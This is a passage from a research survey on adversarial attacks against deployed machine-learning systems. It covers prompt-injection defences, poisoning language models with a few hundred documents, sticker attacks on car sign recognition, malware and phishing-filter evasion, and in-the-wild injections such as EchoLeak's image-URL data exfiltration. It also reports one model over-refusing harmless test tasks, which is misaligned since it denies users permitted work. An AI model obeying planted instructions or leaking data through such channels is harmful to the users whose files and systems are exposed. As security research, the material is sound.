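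*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that run commands on a computer, along with a similar tool called Progent. The simplified version kept only a fixed policy derived from the user's request and left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. Neither tool lowered the attack success rate by an amount distinguishable from chance, while a model trained to resist injections did measurably better. The result applies only to these adaptations, but it suggests that the name CaMeL on a product would not be enough to show that it has the original design's protections.

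### Larger models and more reasoning

A more capable agent isn't necessarily safer. In tests by He and colleagues on unprotected models, the same adaptive search hijacked a model with 8 billion parameters on 17.5% of tasks and one with 27 billion on 70%. The smaller model often fails at whatever it attempts, including the attacker's task. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the weakest and the strongest models were both hard to hijack.

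| Model, without CaMeL | User's task finished, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |

Flash Lite's attack rate is probably low because the model is not very capable. GPT-5.5 completed the most user tasks and still resisted every injection, so weakness can't explain its score. The most likely explanation is training against injections. But AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero as evidence of general robustness, since large adaptive tests have found successful attacks on every leading model they covered. Claude Fable 5's task score probably understates its ability, because it often refused harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it mistook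 the test environment for an attack.

Developers' own figures for attack success vary widely with the agent's task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety test report it published with the model in February 2026, gives an attack success rate of 0% for a coding agent, even after 200 attempts. For an agent operating a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time without extra safeguards. With safeguards, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 57% of cases. A company that sees only the coding figure could badly misjudge the risk of using an agent to operate a computer.

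More capable models lose less task success under system designs like CaMeL, because they write better plans. On a set of industrial tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Adding the sealed container for data lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

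Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and a developer can let them reason for longer. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that longer reasoning lowered the success rate of many attacks, often towards zero, without any training against those attacks. There were important exceptions, particularly where the rules were ambiguous and the attacker could exploit a loophole. Longer reasoning also makes every request slower and more expensive, including the vast majority that contain no attack.

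### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on text from the public web, so an adversary can also attack long before release by publishing documents for developers to collect. In the spam experiments, poisoned messages had to make up about 1% of the training messages. Since larger models train on more text, it seemed reasonable to assume that poisoning them would take proportionally more documents.

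In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to make a language model produce gibberish when prompted with a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed in documents that pair the trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, these documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

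An attacker could easily produce 250 web pages but might not be able to get them into a particular developer's training set. The experiment also tested a very simple behaviour, in which the model produced nonsense when the trigger appeared. This is a nuisance but gives the attacker little. It is unclear whether a similar number of documents could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training, or whether the result holds for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters.

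## Tests on commercial products

Most laboratory attacks on image classifiers assume that the attacker has the network's weights and controls the exact input. Someone attacking a car on the road has neither advantage, because the carmaker keeps the network secret and the camera films the scene from changing distances. Other software also decides what to do with the network's output. Researchers have tested whether attacks still work under such conditions for only a handful of products, mainly cars, antivirus programs and phishing filters.

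### Road signs and lane markings

The best-known physical attack targeted a classifier that the researchers had trained themselves, not a commercial product. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and the classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car, which they used only to carry the camera. They had trained the classifier on public pictures of American signs, and they used its weights to design the stickers.

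In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, reported an attack on Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in a Tesla Model S. The group had far more access than an ordinary attacker, because it had broken into the car's computer and could study the vision software directly. Hiding a real lane line from Autopilot took so many markings on the road that a driver would have noticed them. Creating a false line took only three small stickers on the road at an intersection, and Autopilot followed it into the oncoming lane. The group published this as a demonstration, without a success rate. Tesla replied that the attack wasn't a realistic concern, because drivers can take over at any time and should always be ready to.

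An attentive driver may not always be a sufficient defence against attacks on driver-assistance systems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react. They attacked OpenPilot, an open-source system, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Tesla's Autopilot.

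Vendors can also dispute whether an altered sign still has its original meaning. In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. A 2016 Tesla with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye read the sign as 85 and began to accelerate. Mobileye objected that a person might also read it as 85, in which case the camera had made no mistake. A newer Mobileye camera read the sign as 35.

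The largest test so far covers four car models from 2023 and 2024. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including a version of the 2018 stickers. They had no access to the cars' software, so they fitted each attack to two openly available detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. They drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, three times for every combination of car, sign, attack and detector. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign to the driver when it should have.

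| Car | Sign | Remembers a sign that has disappeared | Attack set-ups that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the 30 set-ups (6.67%) worked, though both worked in all three runs. In the original papers, the same three attacks had fooled unfamiliar models 51.6% of the time on average. One of the successful set-ups used the 2018 stickers, which had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%, so a car on sale can be easier to fool than a research model.

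Three runs is a small number, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three about one time in twenty. Wang and colleagues think more runs would have changed little, because the car processes the sign many times in each run and the results never varied. Their claim that the findings generalise to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is too generous. That figure is the combined market share of five brands, one of which they didn't test, and it counts every model those brands sell.

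The researchers told all the manufacturers about the results and agreed not to identify the cars. Readers learn only that the four cars are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, so someone who owns one of these models can't find out whether it is Car 2.

### How a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues found that Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept signs in memory after the signs were hidden. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These three cars still responded as if the sign were there, and cleared it from memory only after passing its position. This design is sensible because a stop sign still applies when a lorry briefly blocks the view of it.

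Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a stop sign as it approaches, and an attack hides the sign 80% of the time on each. Most papers would average over the five and report a success rate of 80%. But if the car detects the sign even once, it remembers it, so the attack must work every time:

0.8⁵ = 0.33

An attacker who puts up a false sign needs only one detection. If each chance again works 80% of the time, the probability of success is

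1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997

Wang and colleagues did a more detailed version of this calculation, which includes the car's speed and how long the car must see a sign to remember it. They applied it to outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, this time giving the attacker full knowledge of the model.

| Hiding attack | Success averaged over distances | Success over the whole approach, with memory |
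|---|---|---|
| 2018 stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 attack | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 attack | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The 2018 stickers work almost perfectly from more than 20 metres away but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, and by then the car needs to detect the sign correctly only once. The 2019 attack also has a version that creates false signs. With memory included, this version succeeds 87.6% of the time, about twice as often as the version that hides signs.

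Tests on products support the prediction about false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a 97% success rate on two commercial systems, with ten runs per scenario. After passing a false sign, the cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing. The testers moved the car away and cleared its memory after each run so that one success wouldn't count several times. They drove on a sunny afternoon. They measured what appeared on the display, so the 97% doesn't show how a car that acts on such signs would respond.

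Memory probably isn't the main reason the hiding attacks failed on the four cars, however. Car 1 doesn't remember signs, and all six set-ups failed against it. Car 2 does remember them, yet it was the only car that any attack fooled. Wang and colleagues can't tell why Car 2 was so vulnerable, because they couldn't look inside it. One of their guesses is that its manufacturer had reduced its sensitivity to avoid false alarms.

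Other software in a car can also cancel out an attack on its object detector. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes an earlier study in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the vehicle when the tracking, planning and control software was also running. Many researchers still test only the model. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), for instance, evaluates its road-sign attack on models trained on two public collections of German and American signs.

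### Malware detectors

Antivirus programs are easier to study than cars, because a researcher can install one and run thousands of files through it. In July 2019, two researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber reported that they had bypassed the malware detector made by Cylance, a company known for using machine learning instead of lists of previously identified malware. They studied a copy of the program and its logs, which showed the score it gave each file. The main model had an override for files that resembled certain trusted programs, including a popular video game. When the researchers added text from the game to malware, its score rose from clearly malicious to safe.

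Adding strings from a video game to malware got all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 past Cylance's malware classifier, as well as close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The method is essentially the good-word attack on spam filters, which adds innocent words to spam. Cylance denied that it was a universal bypass, saying that other parts of the product could still stop the malware, and released a fix within days.

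An attacker can get malware past antivirus software without studying how the software works. Wei Song and colleagues (2022) built a system that makes small changes to malware without breaking it and learns from each attempt which changes help. It got 74% to 97% of samples past two research detectors, and 32% to 48% past commercial antivirus products. Song and colleagues tested only the scan of a file before it runs, but many products also monitor what a program does once it is running.

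### Chrome's phishing filter

A phishing page imitates the login page of a company such as PayPal to collect passwords. Google's Chrome browser checks pages in three ways. It looks up the address on a blocklist, scores the page's text and code with a simple classifier, and uses a neural network to compare a screenshot of the page with sites that phishers often imitate. The network runs on the user's computer, so anyone can reverse-engineer it.

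In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues copied the network out of the memory of Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. The network's file was only 3 megabytes. The network stored all its values as whole numbers to save space and couldn't compute gradients, but this protected it no better than hidden gradients had protected the image defences of 2018. The researchers rebuilt it with ordinary decimal numbers, ran a gradient attack on the screenshot, and placed the resulting changes on the page as a nearly transparent layer.

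The test used 135 real phishing pages that the network had caught. Changing each page took an average of 10.7 minutes on a laptop processor, and the network then missed all 135. Only 20 of the pages also needed changes to get past the text classifier, and a method published in 2016 by members of the same research group still worked for those.

The changes were hard for people to see. When 23 computer science students looked for altered areas, they correctly identified 34.0% of the altered pages but also reported alterations on 33.1% of the original ones.

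The 135 out of 135 result covers the classifiers inside the browser, not Google's blocklist. Miao and colleagues kept the pages away from the blocklist by running everything locally, which meant switching off the exception that stops Chrome from classifying pages stored on the user's own machine. They also tried two simple defences. Retraining the network on 50 altered pages let it catch the other 85, and blurring the screenshots let it catch 92 of the 135. They didn't adapt their attack to either defence, so neither figure is strong evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

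A criminal may not need such an elaborate attack. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh's *PhishLang* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which Google's in-browser detector caught only 14% of real phishing pages. If that is still roughly right, a perfect evasion method would raise the share of missed pages from 86% to 100%, a small gain for the work of extracting and rebuilding a neural network. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh report that their detector, a small language model that reads the page's code, catches 91.4% of new phishing pages. They also tried 16 kinds of evasion on it and fixed the weaknesses they found, but they were testing their own tool.

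Attacks that require few resources do less damage. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, tested 18 research detectors against 12 kinds of evasion, emphasizing changes that a phisher would have the resources to make. The realistic evasions reduced detection by 3% to 10%, and some detectors were unaffected. Since most phishing attempts fail anyway, a phisher has little reason to put many resources into any one page. But small losses still matter when a filter has to check millions of pages.

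### Whether the pages also fool people

A phishing page that gets past a filter still has to deceive a user. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) obtained hundreds of real phishing pages from a security company they call Sigma. Sigma's detector, which compares each page with the websites of known brands, had given these pages middling scores, too low to block them automatically. Sigma's analysts later confirmed by hand that the pages were phishing.

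Draganovic and colleagues showed screenshots of 18 of these pages and two genuine ones to 126 people, without mentioning phishing. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each showed a page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5. People who described themselves as IT experts were no more suspicious than others at the start, but they were later. People who knew a brand were slightly easier to deceive than those who didn't.

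Pages near the end of the survey got lower ratings, especially one that looked nothing like the real Netflix site. Growing suspicion may explain some of this drop, because every participant saw the most convincing pages first and the crudest ones last. We also can't estimate from this study how many evasive pages are dangerous, because most of the pages from Sigma were poorly made and Draganovic and colleagues deliberately chose a mixture. Agreeing that a screenshot shows a brand's page is also very different from typing in a password, which people would normally decide partly from the web address and how they reached the page.

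A company with limited staff should focus on fixing the attacks that fool both its product and people. Standard robustness scores don't measure whether an attack would fool a person, because they count a clumsy imitation and a perfect one as the same error.

### Buying a way into the training data

In the experiment where 250 documents were enough to poison a language model, the researchers added the documents to the training data themselves. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had studied whether an outsider could get data into the large collections that developers download from the web. They looked at ten image collections, including LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned pictures.

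A collection of training pictures is often a list of web addresses. Its creators check the pictures once, and each developer who uses the list later downloads them again. By then, some of the websites have closed and their domain names are back on sale. Whoever buys a name decides what the next developer downloads from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Earlier laboratory work had found that this share was enough for some attacks on models that learn from captioned images. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired names and saw download requests arrive, but never served any harmful pictures.

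Carlini and colleagues' other method targets Wikipedia, which many developers use through regular snapshots. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even after they undo it on the site. The researchers estimated that the timing was predictable enough for an attacker to alter 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot.

The researchers told the maintainers and proposed inexpensive fixes that don't require a more robust model. A list of addresses can include a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture, so that the developer's program rejects any picture that has changed since the original check. Several maintainers adopted this, although it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking snapshots of articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until volunteers have had time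 to review them.

The study showed that an attacker could cheaply get pictures into the data that developers download for training. It did not include training a model on poisoned downloads, and a developer who filters the data might remove some of the attacker's pictures before training.

### What outsiders can't find out

A test of a commercial product applies only to the version tested. Miao and colleagues extracted Chrome's neural network from the running browser instead of the disk in case Google had updated it over the internet, but Google could have replaced it soon after the test. The paper that introduced the 2022 attack on road signs reported success against a commercial car, but Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce this on any of the four cars they tested. The earlier paper doesn't name its car, so readers can't tell whether the attack was unreliable, the cars differed, or the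 manufacturer had fixed the problem without announcing it.

Published success rates are also probably too high, because researchers who fail to fool a car have little to publish. Wang and colleagues are unusual in reporting 28 failures. If they had reported only the two set-ups that worked, readers would have seen two attacks that worked every time. They also note that the two earlier studies of hidden or false signs on commercial cars ran each attack only once. However, a company that finds a serious weakness in its own product has good reason not to disclose it, so successful attacks may go unreported too.

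Companies that cooperate often require anonymity, as the carmakers and Sigma did. Anonymity gives researchers data they would not otherwise have, but prevents anyone else from repeating the test.

### Inside a product with millions of users

Ivan Evtimov, who had helped design the 2018 stickers, later co-wrote *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which describes what a team at Microsoft learned from attacking machine-learning systems used by millions of people. The team had full knowledge of the code and models, which outsiders lack. The paper doesn't name the products or give any success rates, so it is closer to expert testimony than to an experiment. It is still valuable because hardly anyone else with this kind of access has published their findings.

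They concluded that the usual perturbation budget was wrong for these systems, partly because most relevant attackers couldn't make tiny changes to the pixels a model receives. A defence that guarantees the right answer for pixel changes of up to 8/255 therefore doesn't cover the most likely attacks, such as someone holding up a printed picture of an object. The system should reject such a picture as invalid, but research datasets rarely distinguish a printed stop sign from a real one. A voice-command system should likewise ignore recorded voices, but the standard dataset for these had only 18,000 clips.

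Published defences also tend to protect one model at a time. Many of the weaknesses that Evtimov and colleagues found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, as with Cylance's override. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next had to process something it wasn't built to handle. Making each model more accurate wouldn't have fixed this.

On the other hand, an attacker on a live system may not get unlimited attempts, and Evtimov and colleagues seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system. A product could therefore stop responding after several suspicious inputs. This defence would not improve a model's score on RobustBench. With video, physical attacks worked in some frames and failed in others, and a system could treat that inconsistency as a warning sign.

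Retraining, the standard remedy in research, was slow. Other software had stored the old model's outputs and depended on new outputs following the same pattern, so engineers had to run both versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data. Known weaknesses could remain unfixed for long periods. Evtimov and colleagues found it more practical to leave the model unchanged and add separate defences around it that engineers could update as soon as a new attack appeared.

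## Records of what real attackers do

The researchers who attacked cars, antivirus programs and Chrome's phishing filter stopped once they had shown that an attack worked. Evidence of what criminals do has to come from other sources, such as incident reports, data from companies under attack and scans of the web. Most of this evidence concerns phishing, because phishers face machine-learning filters every day and each attempt leaves a web page or e-mail to examine.

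### The search for gradient attacks

In July 2022, academics and people from industry met in Germany for a seminar on the security of machine learning. Some of the industry participants repeatedly said about the research that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), most of whom had been at the seminar, then looked for evidence. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI systems, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from anyone computing gradients.

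That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the database relies largely on news reports and so includes an attack only if the victim notices it, works out the cause and tells somebody. A company whose filter lets through a well-made phishing page may never find out.

The group therefore asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Their scores were close to the boundary between phishing and legitimate, so experts had to judge the pages by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. A phisher can produce such a page without knowing that the detector exists, by using a new design.

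Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a small subset of the remaining pages. They found tricks that phishers have used for decades, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* comes with screenshots of 100 evasive pages, so others can check this finding. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* summarises a later talk in which two members of the group presented 11 evasion tactics. One of the speakers worked for Robust Intelligence, which sold protection for machine-learning models and had no commercial reason to play down sophisticated attacks.

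However, the sample contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about. It would include a page from an attack that stopped as soon as it crossed the decision boundary, but the experts would never see a page from an attack that continued until the detector's confidence was high. The study shows that old tricks are enough to make a modern detector uncertain, but it can't rule out that some attackers use better methods. The group's own answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)."

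Later papers have repeated the finding more firmly. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that looks for break-ins in network traffic, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade it. The source is again Apruzzese and his co-authors, so the paper adds no independent evidence. The claim also supports the paper's argument against spending money on expensive defences.

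### Facebook's layers and an evasion contest

The same group described how Facebook detects spam. The system has four layers, each of which mixes machine learning with other techniques. The early layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as an account sending thousands of variations to find out which ones get through. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message affected it.

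This design interferes with most of the attacks that researchers run. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer, for instance, had to send thousands of test messages, and Facebook's early layers are meant to stop an account that does that, whatever the messages say. The delay also makes it harder to get the kind of feedback that Graham-Cumming used to beat his own filter. A laboratory attack on a copy of the last layer wouldn't test any of these defenses. But the case study describes what the system is designed to do and doesn't measure how much spam gets past it.

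The group's other case study was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query. Teams that used fewer queries ranked higher. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied entirely on what they knew about phishing and web pages, without an attack algorithm.

So expertise is enough to beat a detector in a few hundred attempts. The contest doesn't show that algorithms are worse, because its rules penalized teams for queries but not for time spent thinking. Anyone with Chrome has a copy of the filter, so a criminal can query it as many times as their computer allows.

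### How phishers respond to defences

Phishers adapt to defences. Abuadbba, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Web Phishing Detection Limitations and Mitigation*, studied 13,000 phishing pages reported to PhishTank, a public list, in June 2020. The pages imitated Facebook, PayPal, Google, Microsoft, eBay or Amazon.

Phishers had put 51.6% of the Facebook imitations, and between 32% and 40% of the others, on ordinary hosting services, including Google's own. A page on such a service has a reputable web address, and its code may look much like that of innocent pages built from the same templates. Abuadbba and colleagues found this resemblance in 12% to 24% of the pages, depending on the brand.

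Between 8% and 20% of the pages hid their real content behind a script that runs only in the visitor's browser, so a scanner that reads the page's source code finds no login form. Other pages first asked visitors to prove they were human, or requested identity documents instead of passwords, which a detector trained to look for password fields could miss.

Abuadbba and colleagues present these habits as the causes of successful evasion, which goes somewhat beyond their data. They didn't run the 13,000 pages through a detector to see which habits made the difference. Phishers would also have reasons for some of the habits even if no filter existed, since free hosting saves money and stolen identity documents are valuable. As a remedy, the researchers proposed checking facts that a phisher can't easily alter, such as a web domain's age in public registration records.

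*A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, draws on 5,181 malicious e-mails that passed commercial filters and were reported by employees of five companies between January and October 2024. Each month, the companies receive over 60 million e-mails. The filters remove 17% of them, employees report about 14,000 of the rest as suspicious, and experts confirm about 500 of those as malicious.

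Of these, 1,551 led to a working phishing page, and 1,137 of those pages imitated the five companies' own login pages. The typical phisher had registered the domain 24 days before sending the e-mail. Research from 2009 found that phishers sent their messages around the time the site appeared, and filters came to treat a very new domain as a warning sign. Registering early looks like a response to this, but an incomplete one, because several security companies count a domain as new for 90 days and only 102 of the 522 domains were older than that. Some of those 102 were legitimate small-business websites that phishers had broken into.

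Boulila and colleagues also counted the tricks in the messages and pages.

| What the phishers did | Defence it probably targets | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Put Cloudflare's Turnstile, a test for automated visitors, in front of the page | Scanners that open links | 943 |
| Used Google's reCAPTCHA, a similar test | Scanners that open links | 314 |
| Added many blank lines and a long random text | Text classifiers | at least 270 |
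| Shifted all the page's colours slightly | Image comparison | 103 |
| Asked for a one-time password sent in another message | Scanners that open links | 47 |
| Put stray characters before the web address in a QR code | Programs that extract links | 35 |

The random text resembles a crude version of the good-word attack on spam filters from the early 2000s. The faulty QR codes exploited an ordinary software bug. A phone's camera ignores the stray characters in them and opens the page, but two of three leading e-mail security products failed to find the link when Boulila and colleagues tested them in April 2024. Both vendors have since fixed the bug.

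The colour shift is the closest thing in these records to a laboratory adversarial example. It rotates every colour by 4 degrees around the colour wheel. For a strong blue with red, green and blue values of 24, 119 and 242, the values change by about 10, 3 and 6 steps out of 255, while black, white and grey stay the same. That is roughly the size of the usual 8/255 limit on perturbations, and few people would notice it. But the phishers applied the same rotation to every page, which takes one line of code and no knowledge of any model.

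The colour shift may not have helped the attackers. It made no difference to Boulila and colleagues' own tool, which compares screenshots mainly in greyscale, and they couldn't inspect the commercial filters to find out which trick got a message through. Their sample also leaves out phishing e-mails that nobody reported.

Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes phishing kits that produce such variations automatically by changing a page's layout, colours and logo. One kit, NakedPages, gives the page a new random title each time it loads. Push Security sells protection against phishing, but its examples are specific enough for others to check. These kits automate evasion without gradients, producing many random versions instead of searching for the best one.

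### Videos, faces and aircraft

Outside phishing, the records are mostly single cases, and the quality of the documentation varies a lot.

In March 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them during upload, so roughly 300,000 got onto the site at least briefly. It looked for copies by matching new uploads against known versions. People cut the video, filmed it from a screen or edited it in other ways, and Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. It then began matching the sound as well.

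Facebook blamed a core group of users who kept uploading versions designed to defeat its detection. It also acknowledged that others had filmed their screens or shared news clips without trying to evade detection, so the 800 versions were not all deliberate evasions. These precise figures all come from Facebook, and outsiders could not check them.

Fraud against face verification is better documented because some cases went to court. According to US prosecutors, a man from New Jersey collected millions of dollars in unemployment benefits from California under stolen identities. He forged driving licences with the victims' details and photographs of himself in various wigs. When the verification service asked for a selfie to compare with the licence, he put on the matching wig. The failure was in accepting the forged licence, since the face-matching model correctly matched two pictures of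 the same man.

Prosecutors in Shanghai described a different method in 2021. Two men had bought photographs and personal details, animated the faces to blink and nod, and used a modified phone to send the video to the tax authority's identity check in place of the camera's picture. They used the verified accounts to issue false invoices worth around 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. In this case the software did accept a fake as a live person, but the men fooled it by replacing the camera's input rather than by searching for a small change to the image.

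The aircraft case is the hardest to judge. Satellite pictures from 2023 show car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect against drones. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. This would matter for missiles that compare their camera image with a stored picture of the target.

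The tyres are real, but outside observers inferred their purpose, and no public evidence shows that they ever made a weapon miss. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit bombers that had tyres on their wings, but people were steering most of those drones, so the raid is weak evidence about whether tyres defeat image matching.

### Instructions planted for language models

Reports about attacks on language-model agents often mix flaws that researchers found with attacks that criminals carried out. EchoLeak is a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's e-mails and files. The security company Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

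To exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's widely used Copilot, an attacker only had to send an e-mail, which the victim didn't need to open. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that e-mail together with confidential material and follow the e-mail's instructions to put the confidential text into the web address of an image. Loading the image would send the text to the attacker. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections missed the e-mail because its wording seemed to address a human reader. No victim is known, and Microsoft said no customer had been affected when it fixed the flaw on its own servers.

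In July 2025, a hostile outsider inserted instructions to delete files into a published version of Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon said this harmed no customer's systems.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions (injections). They checked the matches, partly by hand, and removed tutorials and news articles that only discuss such phrases. This left injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Examples from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. The table sorts them by purpose, and an injection can count under more than one.

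| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system reading the page | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, aim unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections aren't criminal. Website operators put 78.4% of them on their own sites, apparently to annoy or repel programs that collect their content. The most common template is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Nine of the 13 attempts at data theft were only requests for the model to reveal its developer's instructions.

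Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work, in 5,200 trials with 13 models that had to summarise web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, so that a model could distinguish a hidden comment from an article, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are low compared with those of adaptive attacks in the laboratory, but the people who wrote the injections mostly hadn't tried very hard.

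Google reached similar conclusions in April 2026 from its own scan of Common Crawl. It found pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to promote a business, and requests that assistants keep away. A small number of pages contained instructions meant to steal data or make an assistant delete the user's files, though Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

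Google also reported that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute number, so the rise could be from 100 to 132. Google and Khodayari's team both began by searching Common Crawl for known phrases, so both would miss attackers who avoid those phrases. The archive also has little social media and nothing behind a login.

Some websites provide a file called llms.txt specifically for AI systems, so a prompt injection placed there would be especially likely to reach a model. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found prompt injections in only a few.

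Security vendors describe the same situation in more alarming terms. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, says criminals are using such injections as weapons. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, and the article lists the company's products that protect against the threat. Its main example is a real and clearly malicious scam page for "military glasses", which contained hidden instructions telling an AI ad reviewer to approve it. One page had 24 such attempts, each concealed or worded differently. Most of the injections in the other scans show much less effort.

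But Unit 42 also says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking system in use. It rates severity by what the attacker wanted, because it has little information on which injections work. A hidden instruction for an AI system to delete its database is therefore rated "critical" even if no system would obey it. Google treated very similar commands as experiments or pranks.

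Press coverage can omit these qualifications. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, although Google's scan, one of the sources it covered, had found mostly harmless or clumsy attempts.

Criminals seem to be interested in prompt injection. Proofpoint, which sells e-mail security, reported in July 2026 that sellers on closed forums were developing and advertising tools for it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the tools hide instructions in PDFs, e-mails, web pages and calendar invitations, and cost $150 a month. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) relays the company's view that attackers are preparing new techniques. That is a reasonable reading of the advertisements, but they show only that sellers hope for buyers, and sellers have reason to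 exaggerate what their tools can do.

The largest count comes from the antivirus company ESET. It examined 900,000 skills, which are small add-ons for AI agents, and found thousands that were malicious and tens of thousands that were suspicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026). This is probably better evidence of criminal activity than the web scans, since somebody had to build each malicious add-on and publish it where users would find it. However, ESET counted the add-ons on offer, not the users infected. Users also have to install an add-on, so many of these may be ordinary malware that doesn't need to fool a model.

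### Why sophisticated attacks could be missing

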